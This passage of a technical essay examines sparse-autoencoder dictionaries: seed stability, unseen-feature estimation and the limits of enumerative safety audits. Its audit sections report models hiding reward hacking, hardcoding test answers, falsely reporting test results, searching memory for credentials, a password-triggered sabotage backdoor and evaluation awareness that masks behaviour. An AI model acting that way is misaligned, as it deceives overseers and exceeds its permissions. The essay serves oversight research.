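The isometry condition in the uniqueness theorems rules out such a dictionary, but nobody could check it directly. With 4,096 atoms and 40 active at once, one would have to check about 10¹⁷⁰ sets of 80 atoms. Nelson and colleagues check only combinations that occur. They take two random activations, collect every atom that is active on either, and require

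(1 − δ)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Dv‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖v‖²

for every v that uses only those atoms. If two autoencoders satisfy this and their codes are varied enough, their dictionaries and codes become identical, up to order and sign, as the reconstruction error goes to zero. While checking the proof in Lean, the researchers found that their original assumption about variety was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one. Like Peng and colleagues' first theorem, this one does not cover hierarchies such as dog and labrador.

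Nelson and colleagues then made three changes to the top-k autoencoder. They allowed negative strengths, so that one latent can represent two opposite directions. They added a penalty for overlap between atoms that are likely to be active together. They also replaced the one-pass encoder with one that updates its output five times. The table gives the results for Pythia-160M. Each row adds one change to the row above. The last column is the number of latents active in both runs, divided by the number active in either.

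| Version | Reconstruction error | Average cosine of matched atoms | Overlap of active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Negative strengths | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Overlap penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

With 40 latents active per activation, an overlap of 0.398 means the two runs share about 23. Allowing negative strengths raises this to about 31. An auditor's claim that a certain feature was active on a certain text is therefore less reproducible than one might expect from the average similarity of 0.81 between atoms.

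On synthetic data, the full set of changes raised the overlap from 0.113 to a nearly perfect 0.997. On Pythia, the five-step encoder gave the best reconstruction but the lowest agreement on both measures in the table. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining problem is mainly optimisation. No version improved both reconstruction and the two agreement measures on either Pythia or DINOv2.

### Making runs agree

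Another way to increase agreement is to restrict which dictionaries an autoencoder may learn. Fel and colleagues require every atom to be a weighted average of real activations. They report that, for image models, the resulting dictionaries are about as stable as those from classical methods and more stable than those from ordinary autoencoders. A relaxed version, which lets atoms deviate slightly from these averages, also reconstructs activations as well as ordinary autoencoders do.

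Tang and colleagues instead tie some latents to directions the analyst already knows. In a synthetic test with 1,000 features, this raised a top-k autoencoder's recovery of the remaining features from 84.9% to 87.6%.

Both methods act like a prior, because they favour some dictionaries before training begins. They can help if the restriction is true of the model, but the agreement it produces between runs is not independent evidence that the restriction is true. For example, an analyst who fixed the atoms to be the neurons would get perfect agreement but learn nothing about the features.

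Gerasimov and colleagues did not impose this restriction. They pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those that recurred most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed about as well as an ordinary dictionary. At least in this setting, a dictionary doesn't need most of the unstable latents to reconstruct well. But the further training also made some latents less reproducible, which suggests that unstable directions help somewhat with reconstruction.

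### A posterior over dictionaries

Bayesian inference could express the uncertainty that remains at a fixed width. The Indian buffet process gives a posterior over the number of atoms in use. Here the number m is fixed, and the unknown is the dictionary D itself:

p(D | data) ∝ p(data | D) · p(D)

The result is a probability distribution over all dictionaries with m atoms. It has many separate peaks, most of which are copies, because reordering a dictionary's atoms doesn't change the fit. Each dictionary therefore appears m! times. For 16,384 atoms, m! has about 62,000 digits.

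This symmetry makes the average dictionary useless. Suppose the posterior puts all its probability on dictionaries whose two atoms are blue and square. Because the order is arbitrary, half the probability goes to (blue, square) and half to (square, blue). The average has two identical atoms, each halfway between blue and square, so it no longer separates colour from shape.

Pairing up the atoms before averaging removes the copies but not the real differences between dictionaries. If an atom in one dictionary is paired with an unrelated, perpendicular atom in another, their average has a cosine of 0.71 with each and may not describe any feature in either dictionary.

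One can average claims instead. "Some atom lies within cosine 0.9 of this direction" is either true or false of any given dictionary, regardless of the order of its atoms. Its posterior probability is the total probability of the dictionaries for which it is true. With random draws from the posterior, this is approximately

(number of draws in which the claim is true) / (number of draws)

The same method works for a claim about a subspace, or for the claim that some latent detects medical text with 95% accuracy. It also works for numbers, such as how many atoms fire on more than one token in a thousand. In each case the analyst has to state the threshold, because a direction may have a neighbour with cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in every dictionary, but no neighbour that reaches 0.9 in any of them.

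Nobody can draw directly from this posterior at the scale of a language model. Gerasimov and colleagues' recurrence rates are averages of this kind of claim over training runs, with a cosine of 0.7. Training runs are the obvious substitute for posterior draws but a poor match for them, because how often training reaches a dictionary depends on the starting weights and the optimiser. Training may rarely reach a dictionary with a low loss and often reach a worse one.

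Two dictionaries can also have very different posterior weights. Suppose they have the same prior probability, but their average log likelihoods differ by a millionth of a nat per token. Over a billion tokens, the difference adds up to 1,000 nats, so the posterior odds are e¹⁰⁰⁰ to one. Counting each run equally would give them the same weight. The statistical model is misspecified, so the posterior's near-certainty would be unjustified, but equal weights do not follow from Bayes' theorem either.

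Finally, both seed studies kept the training text and its order fixed, so their results leave out the uncertainty that comes from a limited sample of text.

### Found in seven runs out of ten

Suppose an analyst has a direction in mind, trains ten autoencoders with different seeds, and finds a matching latent in seven. Let p be the long-run share of such runs that find one. With a uniform prior, under which all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely at first, the posterior is proportional to

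p⁷ · (1 − p)³

This is a Beta(8, 4) distribution, with a mean of 0.67. There is a 95% probability that the chance of the next run finding the feature is between about 0.39 and 0.89. If the direction came from one of the ten runs, that run matches automatically and doesn't count. That leaves six matches in nine runs, and the interval becomes about 0.35 to 0.88.

More runs would narrow the range. With 70 matches in 100 runs, it would be about 0.60 to 0.78. The uniform prior is also questionable, because Gerasimov and colleagues found that most latents recur either almost always or almost never.

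None of these figures is the probability that the model has the feature. To calculate that, the analyst needs a prior probability and estimates of how often runs would find a match if the model has the feature and if it does not. Suppose the prior is 0.5 and each run has a 70% chance of finding a match if the model has the feature. If the chance is only 30% when the model does not have it, matches in seven of ten runs raise the probability to 0.97. If the chance is still 70%, because other structure in the data produces matches, the probability stays at 0.5.

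Researchers do not know these two rates for language models. Gerasimov and colleagues partly checked the second by repeating their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply, although automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well. Most of the stable latents in the trained model therefore depend on something it learned. Some of them could still be mixtures of features, if every run learns the same mixtures.

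## Estimating how many features remain unfound

Analysts keep finding new latents as they add text, widen the dictionary or retrain it. Statisticians have methods for estimating how much remains to be found in such a search. The simplest use only the number of times each item has appeared so far, so they need no theory of what the missing items are like.

### What the singletons reveal

In the early 1940s, after two years of trapping butterflies in British Malaya, the naturalist Alexander Corbet asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would find if he returned (Eriksson, *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, 2026). This question became known as the unseen-species problem.

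The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is the number of species caught exactly once, called singletons, divided by the number of butterflies in the collection. This is the share of butterflies that would have added a new species if each had been the last one caught, since the last butterfly adds a new species only if no other butterfly in the collection belongs to the same one.

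A butterfly has one species, but a token can have many features. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2019), in *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models*, show that nearly the same formula still works:

expected new features in the next observation ≈ K₁/N

Here K₁ is the number of features present in exactly one of the N observations so far. The result is now an expected number, so it can exceed one. To see why it works, take a feature that occurs with probability p. It is absent from N observations and present in the next with probability p(1 − p)ᴺ, and it appears in exactly one of N observations with probability Np(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹. Both expressions hold for any p, and dividing the second by N gives almost the first when p is small.

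Ayed and colleagues prove that no other estimator's worst-case error shrinks at a faster rate as data accumulate. They also derive a confidence interval that needs only the number of features seen at all, exactly once and exactly twice. In data on ten regions of the human genome, the estimate based on 20 Yoruba individuals was 88 new variants in the next person's DNA, with a 95% interval of 65 to 125. With 40 individuals, the estimate fell to 27.

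### Two tails after a billion tokens

K₁/N covers only the next observation. Predicting further ahead requires an assumption about how many rare features there are. *More for less* (Masoero, Camerlenghi and colleagues, 2019) uses the three-parameter beta process, the prior behind the three-parameter buffet, to predict how many new genetic variants a follow-up study will find.

Their formula gives the same two discovery rates as the earlier buffet calculation. After a billion tokens with 20 active features each, the rate is one new feature per 50 million tokens in the ordinary version (σ = 0) and one per 1,400 tokens with c = 1 and σ = 0.5. The table gives other expected values under the same two priors.

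| After a billion tokens | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Features active on more than a tenth of tokens | 46 | 45 |
| Features seen exactly once | 20 | 714,000 |
| Features seen exactly twice | 10 | 178,000 |
| Features seen exactly three times | 7 | 89,000 |
| New features in the next billion tokens | 14 | 591,000 |

The two priors imply about the same number of common features but very different numbers of rare ones. If the σ = 0.5 prior were right and the counts were reliable, Ayed and colleagues' 95% interval would run from one new feature per 1,390 tokens to one per 1,410. Under the ordinary buffet, the interval's upper limit would be one per 6 million. To tell the priors apart, an analyst would therefore need an accurate count of the features that occur once, twice or three times in a billion tokens.

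The growth of the list gives the same information. Between 500 million and a billion tokens, the expected number of new features is 14 under the ordinary buffet and about 418,000 under the other prior. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) shows real examples of both patterns. A North American bird survey recorded 634 species on 3,194 routes, and the last 2,000 or so routes added just over 50 of them. In four cancer data sets, the number of distinct mutations was still growing almost in proportion to the number of patients.

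Once α, c and σ are fixed, Masoero and colleagues' prediction depends on the data only through N. Two samples with the same N would lead to the same forecast, even if one had 20 singletons and the other 700,000. The rest of the data affects the forecast only through the fitted values of the three parameters. Masoero and colleagues fit them by using two-thirds of the sample to predict the discoveries in the remaining third.

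They tested this on mutations from 10,295 patients with 33 types of cancer, using a twentieth of the patients with each cancer to predict how many new mutations the rest would add. The method did about as well as the best existing ones, and better than an earlier Bayesian model that could not represent such heavy tails. Eriksson uses a simpler estimate of σ, the number of singletons divided by the number of distinct types. For the two columns of the table, this ratio would be about 0.05 and 0.5.

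### Why the total is harder than the rate

Eriksson distinguishes "how much could one discover?" from "how much will we discover?" The table estimates how much we will discover from one further billion tokens. The number of features a model has, if there is such a number, concerns how much one could discover.

Each unseen feature adds to the discovery rate in proportion to its frequency, but it adds one to the total however rare it is. Suppose a language model has a billion extra features that each occur on one token in 10¹⁸. Together they would add about one discovery per billion tokens, which an analyst could not distinguish from zero, but they would raise the total by a billion. So for any sample, we can construct two statistical models that fit it about equally well but have very different totals.

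The total would be easy to estimate if every type were equally common. With K equally common types, *The Statistical Compass* (2026) gives the expected number seen in n draws as K(1 − (1 − 1/K)ⁿ). If 1,000 draws produced 632 types, K would be about 1,000. But equal frequency is an unrealistic assumption for butterfly species, words or features.

Even forecasts over a limited range get worse quickly. A classical formula by Good and Toulmin predicts the number of new types in a further sample r times as large as the first:

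r·K₁ − r²·K₂ + r³·K₃ − …

K₂ and K₃ are the numbers of types seen exactly twice and three times. For r = 1 and the ordinary buffet, the sum is 20 − 10 + 6.7 − …, which comes to the 14 in the table. For r = 3, a single feature that occurred 20 times would contribute minus 3.5 billion.

*Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) stabilizes the formula by giving less weight to the later terms. On a text, a random 20% of the words was enough to estimate accurately how many different words the whole contained. But Eriksson explains that, without an assumption about the tail, the largest multiple r for which a forecast can be reliable grows only as the logarithm of the sample size.

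In a well-known attempt to estimate a total, Efron and Thisted (1976) treated words as species and asked how many words Shakespeare knew but never used. *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms* (2025) applies a newer method to the same problem, and its forecasts were closer to the true values than those of rival methods. But the method needed a total vocabulary size as an input, and the paper took that number, 66,534, from the 1976 study.

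It is much easier to put an upper limit on how common an unseen feature could be. Colombi and colleagues derive a limit that assumes nothing about the tail except that the average number of features per observation is finite. With 20 features per token and a billion tokens, their formula gives 95% confidence that every feature occurring on more than about one token in 42 million has already appeared. The limit is the same for both columns of the table, although the expected number of new features in the next billion tokens is 14 in one column and 591,000 in the other. The limit also assumes that the analyst recognises a feature whenever it occurs.

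### Concepts without a latent

All these estimates concern features that the text has not yet activated. A dictionary can also lack a feature that the text activates often. Templeton and colleagues found direct evidence of this in 2024. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London when asked, but their largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* also found, for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, that how often a concept occurs in text is a good predictor of whether a dictionary has a latent for it. A concept became more likely than not to have its own latent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, with about 12 million live latents, that threshold was slightly below one token in 12 million. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a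 dictionary with around a billion live latents.

The rule describes coverage of concepts that people can name and look up. It doesn't give a total because the number of concepts above each threshold is unknown. If the number of features followed the σ = 0.5 tail, halving the threshold frequency would take twice as many live latents but cover only about 41% more features. A dictionary that lacks a latent for a concept may also still represent it by combining other latents. For example, it may represent a borough with latents for London, local government and the letters of the name.

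Researchers can sometimes find rare features with less compute by using specialist text. A concept that occurs once per billion tokens of general text may occur once per thousand tokens in a specialist corpus. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) applies this idea with autoencoders specialised for rare concepts.

### The error that remains

The part of the activations that a dictionary fails to reconstruct is another possible sign of missing features. If all of this error came from missing features, it should shrink towards zero as dictionaries grow.

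Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, trained top-k dictionaries of up to 16 million latents on GPT-4. They measured error on a scale where always predicting the average activation scores 1. For the best dictionary at each computing budget, they fitted

error = 0.09 + 0.056·C^(−0.084)

where C is the computation used, as a fraction of what it took to train GPT-4. The first term is a floor of 9% that more computation would not remove. The rest falls very slowly, and halving it would take about 3,800 times as much computation. The missing part also matters to the model. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions from their largest dictionary, its predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

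The height of the floor is uncertain. In a second fit, for dictionaries trained until they stopped improving, it is about 18% with 128 active latents and 20% with 32. The floor describes how the error behaves over the widths tested and is not an absolute limit. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each one its own latent. They suggest that the activations may contain some other kind of structure, or unstructured noise, which sparse dictionaries capture very inefficiently.

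In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) split this error into two parts. They fitted a linear map to predict the error vector from the original activation. The part it predicts is the linear error, and the remainder is the nonlinear error. Missing features should show up mainly in the linear part. If a dictionary lacks a direction nearly perpendicular to the rest, projecting the activation onto that direction recovers the missing piece, and projection is linear.

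About half of the error vector was linear. In middle layers of two Gemma 2 models, the linear error shrank as dictionaries got wider, but the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant at roughly constant L0. In some other layers, the nonlinear error also fell somewhat. Engels and colleagues therefore infer that what wider dictionaries newly capture comes from the linear error. When they extrapolated to very large widths, some linear error remained too. On this account, only a fraction of the unexplained variance comes from features that a wider dictionary would find.

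Engels and colleagues checked the division by training a new autoencoder on each part of the error from one dictionary. The autoencoder for the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the nonlinear part, and its latents scored about five percentage points higher on interpretability. These gaps are in the expected direction but small, so the nonlinear part may still contain some ordinary features. A better encoder reduced the total error by only 3 to 5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

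Later findings suggest other sources for the nonlinear error. The main comparisons used an L0 of about 60, and Engels and colleagues found less nonlinear error at higher L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso have since put the best L0 for a Gemma-2-2B dictionary at around 200, so part of the error may come from allowing too few active latents. Features that follow a curve could also leave an error that no linear map predicts.

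One cannot convert unexplained variance into a number of features, because 1% of the variance could come from one common feature or a million very rare ones. Larger dictionaries also left large errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones, so a few difficult kinds of text may contribute much of the unexplained variance.

### Why the estimators do not transfer directly

No published work appears to apply unseen-species estimators to the latents of sparse autoencoders. Colombi and colleagues mention a related use, estimating how many times to repeat a query to see every answer a language model can give, but that concerns outputs rather than internal features. There are three obstacles to simply counting latents and applying K₁/N.

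The estimate depends on singletons, which would mostly be missing from an autoencoder's latents. An ecologist can recognise a new butterfly from one specimen, but an autoencoder has to learn a latent from many examples. A feature that occurs once in a billion training tokens has almost no effect on the average loss, so training will almost never give it a latent. The autoencoder's width also caps the number of latents, so a list of features can stop growing because every latent is already in use.

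Masoero and colleagues partly correct for missed occurrences by extending their model to studies that detect each occurrence of a variant only with some probability. If a dictionary detected half of all occurrences, the ordinary buffet's discovery rate after a billion tokens would stay at one new feature per 50 million tokens. With σ = 0.5, it would fall from one per 1,400 to about one per 2,000. But the model assumes that misses are random and equally likely for every variant, while absorption causes systematic misses, as when a latent for words starting with S never fires on "short".

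Splitting causes the opposite error by creating false rare features. Colombi and colleagues study a similar problem in DNA surveys, where a reading error can look like a species that occurs only once (a singleton). A common rule is to stop sampling once the estimated coverage reaches a target. They point out that if the target is at least one minus the error rate, sampling never stops, because errors keep adding new singletons.

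Even a small rate of such errors would greatly inflate the estimate for features. With 20 active features on each of a billion tokens, there are 20 billion occurrences. If one in a million of them registered as a separate, one-off feature, the analyst would count 20,000 false singletons, compared with only 20 real ones under the ordinary buffet. The estimated discovery rate would rise from one per 50 million tokens to one per 50,000, and Eriksson's ratio would rise from 0.05 to 0.98, which looks like an extremely heavy tail.

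The remaining obstacle is that neighbouring tokens are not independent. The name of a minor character may occur 30 times in one novel and nowhere else. If we count tokens, the feature for that name is not a singleton, even though all the evidence for it came from one document. K₁/N would underestimate how many new features the next document will bring. Eriksson makes the same point about butterflies, which cluster by place, and suggests treating each day's catch as one observation. For text, the equivalent is counting the documents in which a feature appears.

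Eriksson's guarantees hold under any dependence within an observation, but they weaken as observations get larger. For a million 1,000-token documents, each with at most 20,000 features, the guarantee under the σ = 0.5 prior permits a typical error of about 240,000 in a forecast of 591,000 new features. Under the ordinary buffet, it permits an error of about 4,000 in a forecast of 14.

Training runs with different random seeds come closer to being independent observations. In Paulo and Belrose's experiment, about 35% of a run's 32,768 latents had no counterpart in any of eight other runs. If this share is typical, Ayed and colleagues' formula predicts that one more run would produce roughly 11,500 new latents. These would be newly found features only if latents that appear in only one run were features of the model.

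## What an audit based on a feature dictionary can claim

Safety auditors check whether a language model might deceive people, resist control or cause other harm. Since at least 2022, some interpretability researchers have hoped to settle this with a list of the model's features. If the list contained everything the model represents, an auditor could check that no entry is dangerous. This approach, known as enumerative safety, would cover even dangers that nobody had thought to test for.

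Even a complete list of features would not be enough. Any model that understands novels or court reports has to represent deception, so finding a deception feature proves little. The auditor would have to show something narrower, for example that no deception feature influences what the model tells users about its own work. That requires knowing what each feature does as well as what it responds to.

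### What recent audits have found

The audits published in 2025 and 2026 had more limited aims, and none of those described here claims to have listed everything a model represents.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. The model exploited known biases in its reward model, the system that scores answers during training, and had learned not to admit this. Three of the four teams succeeded. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. The available techniques also included behavioural tests and interpretability tools, so the result does not show how much a feature dictionary contributed.

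Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared such tools separately in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator questioned each model, with or without an extra tool, and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. With chat alone, 35.5% of runs succeeded. With the best tool, in which another model wrote many varied texts for the tested model to continue, 58.0% did.

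The sparse autoencoder tool took 50 generic prompts, listed the 50 most active latents at each token, and discarded tokens where those latents had no common theme. It helped little overall, but for one of the models that were sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator's successes rose from 1 to 8 out of 16 runs. Latents for AI governance had prompted the investigator to ask about AI policy. Three other tools led to 14 or 15 successes on that model.

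Another group of models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into the code. The autoencoder's list of latents included one for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigators kept asking general coding questions and missed the cheating. So an auditor can have the relevant latent on the list and still not work out what it means.

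AuditBench measures whether an investigator finds one planted behaviour, but it cannot measure whether an audit is complete, because Llama has other quirks and nobody has a full list of them.

Anthropic has also used dictionaries on its own models before release. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic chose latents that matched a list of concerns, including deception, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking (gaming the scoring of a task). It then sampled transcripts from training and flagged those where a latent's highest activation was in the top 1% of a reference set. In one flagged transcript, a latent for "strategic manipulation" fired while the model searched for files about how its work would be scored.

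A threshold like this produces many false alarms. If 100 latents each independently flagged a random 1% of harmless transcripts, about 63% of them would be flagged at least once. Anthropic therefore grouped the flagged transcripts, removed groups where the model was only reading or writing fiction about a concept, and reviewed the most worrying ones by hand. This procedure can find problems, but it was not designed to show that there are no others.

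More recent audits rely less on dictionaries. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. This method has no fixed list of latents, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a dictionary width and has no latents to count. On an auditing benchmark, investigators using this tool outperformed the baselines and could succeed even without the training data.

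Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses the same method. In one coding session, the model reported test results although it had no way to run code. Descriptions of its activations at that point included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session". Anthropic concluded that none of the patterns it found indicated significant misalignment. But the investigators looked only at transcripts, mostly from an early version of the model, that behavioural monitoring had already flagged, so they would not have examined a dangerous representation that left no trace in the model's behaviour.

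Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states its overall conclusion as a probability, calling unknown misalignment that is both severe and present across most situations "very unlikely". It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, a review of the actual training and the alignment assessment. In Bayesian terms, the earlier models help set a prior and the assessment provides data. The report also warns that misalignment limited to particular contexts may be harder to find than Anthropic expects.

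### Three different claims

An audit can make three claims about features that sound similar but need very different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The model has a feature for X | A direction that responds to X in new text and affects the model's output |
| We found no feature for X | The chance that the search would have found such a feature if it existed |
| The list is complete | A probability distribution for the number of features still missing |

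Most findings in the system cards are of the first kind. For example, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 represented some of its reckless actions as transgressive while taking them.

The evidence for such a claim can be strong. In one transcript, Claude Mythos Preview lacked the credentials to complete a task and began searching the computer's memory for them. A latent for unsafe and risky code was active. When Anthropic suppressed this latent, the model stopped looking for credentials and tried ordinary methods. When Anthropic amplified it, the model also searched less often, but because it called the task unsafe and refused.

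The latent therefore affects behaviour, but an auditor cannot tell from its label in which direction. Deleting every feature with an alarming name might remove part of what makes the model refuse.

An existence claim, such as the claim that a model has a direction that tracks risky code, does not depend on the total number of features. A wider dictionary might split the latent for risky code into several, and another training run might change the latent's direction, but the model could still have a direction that tracks risky code. Whether that direction is one feature or a mixture of several is a separate question.

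### The chance of finding a feature

An audit's failure to find a feature for X is evidence that the feature is absent only if the search would probably have found it if it were present.

The first requirement is enough text. If a feature is active on a fraction p of tokens, the chance that it never appears in N independent tokens is

(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−pN)

An audit needs about 3/p tokens to have a 95% chance of seeing a feature at least once, where p is the fraction of tokens on which the feature is active. That is about 3 million tokens for a feature active on one token in a million, and 3 billion for one active on one token in a billion.

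Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so it is safer to let p be the share of documents that contain the feature. If p is one in a million, the audit needs 3 million documents, or 3 billion tokens if each document has 1,000.

A feature that appears in the text can still go unnoticed. The dictionary needs a latent for it, and the auditor has to recognise what the latent represents. Suppose the dictionary covers 60% of safety-relevant features, as the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet did for London's boroughs, and auditors correctly interpret 80% of the latents that matter. With enough text for a 95% chance of an appearance, the overall chance of finding the feature is

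0.95 × 0.60 × 0.80 ≈ 0.46

More text raises only the first factor, so the chance could never exceed 0.48 with this dictionary and these auditors.

Let π be the prior probability that the model has the feature, and let d be the chance that the audit finds it if it exists. Assume that the audit never reports a feature that isn't there. If it finds nothing, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the feature exists anyway:

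π(1 − d) / (1 − πd)

| Prior | After a search with d = 0.95 | d = 0.5 | d = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 50% | 4.8% | 33% | 50% |

The last column covers features that never fire on the audit text. Suppose someone has trained a model to sabotage code whenever a prompt contains a certain password, and the sabotage feature fires only then. If the audit text doesn't include the password, the activations contain no sign of the feature whether or not the model has it. The evidence is equally likely either way, so the probability that the model has the feature stays at its prior value, even if the audit adds a billion more tokens without the password.

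Something similar may have happened in AuditBench. Some of the models gave only positive feedback to users who said they were researchers at Anthropic, and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the tools that examine activations helped find this, probably because the generic prompts did not include such a user. A tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation produced users who said they were from Anthropic, and the investigator then found the behaviour in 14 or 15 runs out of 16.

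A model can also react to the audit itself. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reviews the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's analysis of activations found that in 43% of audit transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and this influenced a choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The review finds this result unclearly worded and criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of how the awareness changes behaviour. If some features are active only when a model treats a situation as real, tests that it recognises as tests will not reveal them.

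A capable model might also cause harm so rarely that a test is unlikely to catch it. Anthropic describes a model that takes a harmful action a few times in a large deployment but never in a smaller test. If the action occurred in one conversation in 10 million, a test would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance that it occurs at least once.

### From one feature to a complete list

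A search that works well for each feature can still fail to find them all. Suppose a model has 20 features relevant to safety and an audit finds each with an independent probability of 0.95. The chance that it finds all 20 is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

On average, the audit misses one of the 20 features. If the misses are not independent, the chance of finding all 20 could be anywhere from zero to 0.95. It is highest when a single cause, such as an unsuitable layer, makes the audit miss either all the features or none.

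If an audit misses features only because it uses too little text, a fairly modest increase in text can fix the problem. For 20 independent features that each occur on a fraction p of tokens, about 6/p tokens give a 95% chance of seeing every feature at least once. That is about twice as many tokens as a single feature requires. More text will not help with features that the dictionary lacks or the auditor misreads.

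This calculation also assumes that the auditor knows there are 20 relevant features. In a real audit that number is unknown, and the auditor can't infer it from a good reconstruction score. The nine-atom dictionary of coloured shapes reconstructs every activation perfectly, but an auditor would find no single latent in it that fires on everything blue, even if the network handles colour separately from shape.

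A dictionary can also miss many rare features and still have a small average error. Suppose a feature accounts for a quarter of an activation's variance when it is active, but is active on only one token in a million. Leaving it out adds 0.000025 percentage points to the unexplained share of variance. A dictionary that explains 99% of the variance could therefore lack 40,000 such features, provided they rarely occur together.

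To claim completeness, the auditor needs a posterior for the number of missing features with most of its probability on zero. If the posterior is a Poisson distribution with mean λ, the probability that nothing is missing is e^(−λ). This probability is at least 95% only if λ is no more than about 0.05.

The two versions of the Indian buffet process used earlier show how much this depends on the prior. After a billion tokens with 20 features each, the ordinary version predicts about 14 new features in the next billion. The chance of finding none is about one in a million, so an auditor who claimed to have found every feature would almost certainly be proved wrong by doubling the text.

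An auditor may care only about features relevant to safety. If one in a thousand features, at random, is relevant, the ordinary version predicts 0.014 new relevant features in the next billion tokens, with a 98.6% chance of none. The version with a heavier tail (σ = 0.5) predicts 591,000 new features, of which 591 would be relevant, and the chance of no relevant ones is practically zero. Both predictions assume that the auditor recognised every feature that appeared in the first billion tokens.

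Autoencoders do not provide the counts needed to choose between these priors. Both priors allow infinitely many features, so no finite list could be complete under either. A prior with a finite total allows a complete list, but then the claim of completeness rests partly on an assumption the auditor made before looking at the model.

### Auditing without a complete list

One reply is that auditors should give up on listing everything and instead test for known dangers, which they can do with probes trained on labelled activations. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) reviews two large comparisons. In one, covering 113 classification tasks on Gemma-2-9B, classifiers that used an autoencoder's latents did no better than those that used the activations directly. In the other, covering 500 concepts, four simpler methods outperformed the autoencoder.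 This makes sense because a reconstruction cannot contain more information than the original activation.

Probes also make it easier to measure how often a search fails. If a probe catches all 300 new examples of deception in a test, the auditor can be 95% confident that it would catch at least 99% of similar examples. This supports "we found no sign of deception" far better than a list of latents can. But the examples have to resemble the deception that matters, and people can write stories and dialogues about lying much more easily than they can collect cases of a model deceiving its developers for its own ends. Auditors also have to think of a danger before they can train a probe for it, so probes lack the main attraction of enumerative safety.

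An auditor can also bound how much the missing features matter. This involves replacing the model's activations with a dictionary's reconstructions and measuring how much the output changes on a given text. If it hardly changes, the missing features have little effect on the output for that text, however many there are.

But this measure is usually an average. If predictions change by 0.01 on average, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different), predictions for up to 2% of tokens could still change by 0.5 or more. To show that such large changes affect at most one token in a million, the average would have to be below half a millionth. Existing dictionaries are far from that, as the damage to GPT-4's predictions in Gao and colleagues' experiment shows.

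The auditor can also set an upper bound on a behaviour's rate without using features. If a behaviour appears in none of N independent tests, its rate in similar situations is below 3/N with 95% confidence. Anthropic ran about 4,100 automated investigations of Claude Mythos 5.1, so a behaviour that never appeared would have a rate below about one in 1,400 such investigations.

Some behaviours Anthropic cares about are much rarer than that in ordinary use. Its internal monitoring found the model working around safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A random sample of 4,100 completions would have had at most a 34% chance of including even one case. Investigations designed to provoke bad behaviour can do better than random sampling, but then the 3/N limit applies to the provoked situations, not to ordinary use.

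Peng, Movva and colleagues propose a third approach, which keeps dictionaries but uses them to suggest concepts that the researcher could not have named in advance. They argue that dictionaries are best at this. In one study they describe, a language model wrote a couplet whose lines ended in "grab it" and "rabbit". A latent for "rabbit" was already active when the model had just finished the first line. Intervening on the model confirmed that it prepares the rhyme before writing the second line.

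When a latent suggests a concept, researchers can test that concept by other means, so an unreliable latent does little lasting harm. These tests protect against false discoveries but not omissions, because researchers won't test a concept that the dictionary never suggests. The approach can therefore support the claim that a feature exists, but it cannot show that a list of features is complete, and Peng, Movva and colleagues do not say that it can.

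AuditBench is a hard test of this proposal because its investigators do not know in advance what they are looking for. The success with AI regulation is the kind of discovery that Peng, Movva and colleagues have in mind. On average, however, the autoencoder added little, and prompting methods that required fewer resources found more. This may be partly because the investigator, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, made poor use of the autoencoder's output. A more capable investigator might benefit more.

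### What an audit report should state

Readers can judge a claim about features only if they know which choices it depends on. An audit that uses a dictionary should report at least the following.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Layer | The layers examined and the exact version of the model |
| Data | The sources, the number of tokens and documents, and the situations left out |
| Width | Every width tried, and which findings changed from one to another |
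| Sparsity | The L0 or k, and which findings changed at other values |
| Runs | The number of random seeds, and the share of runs that found each reported latent |
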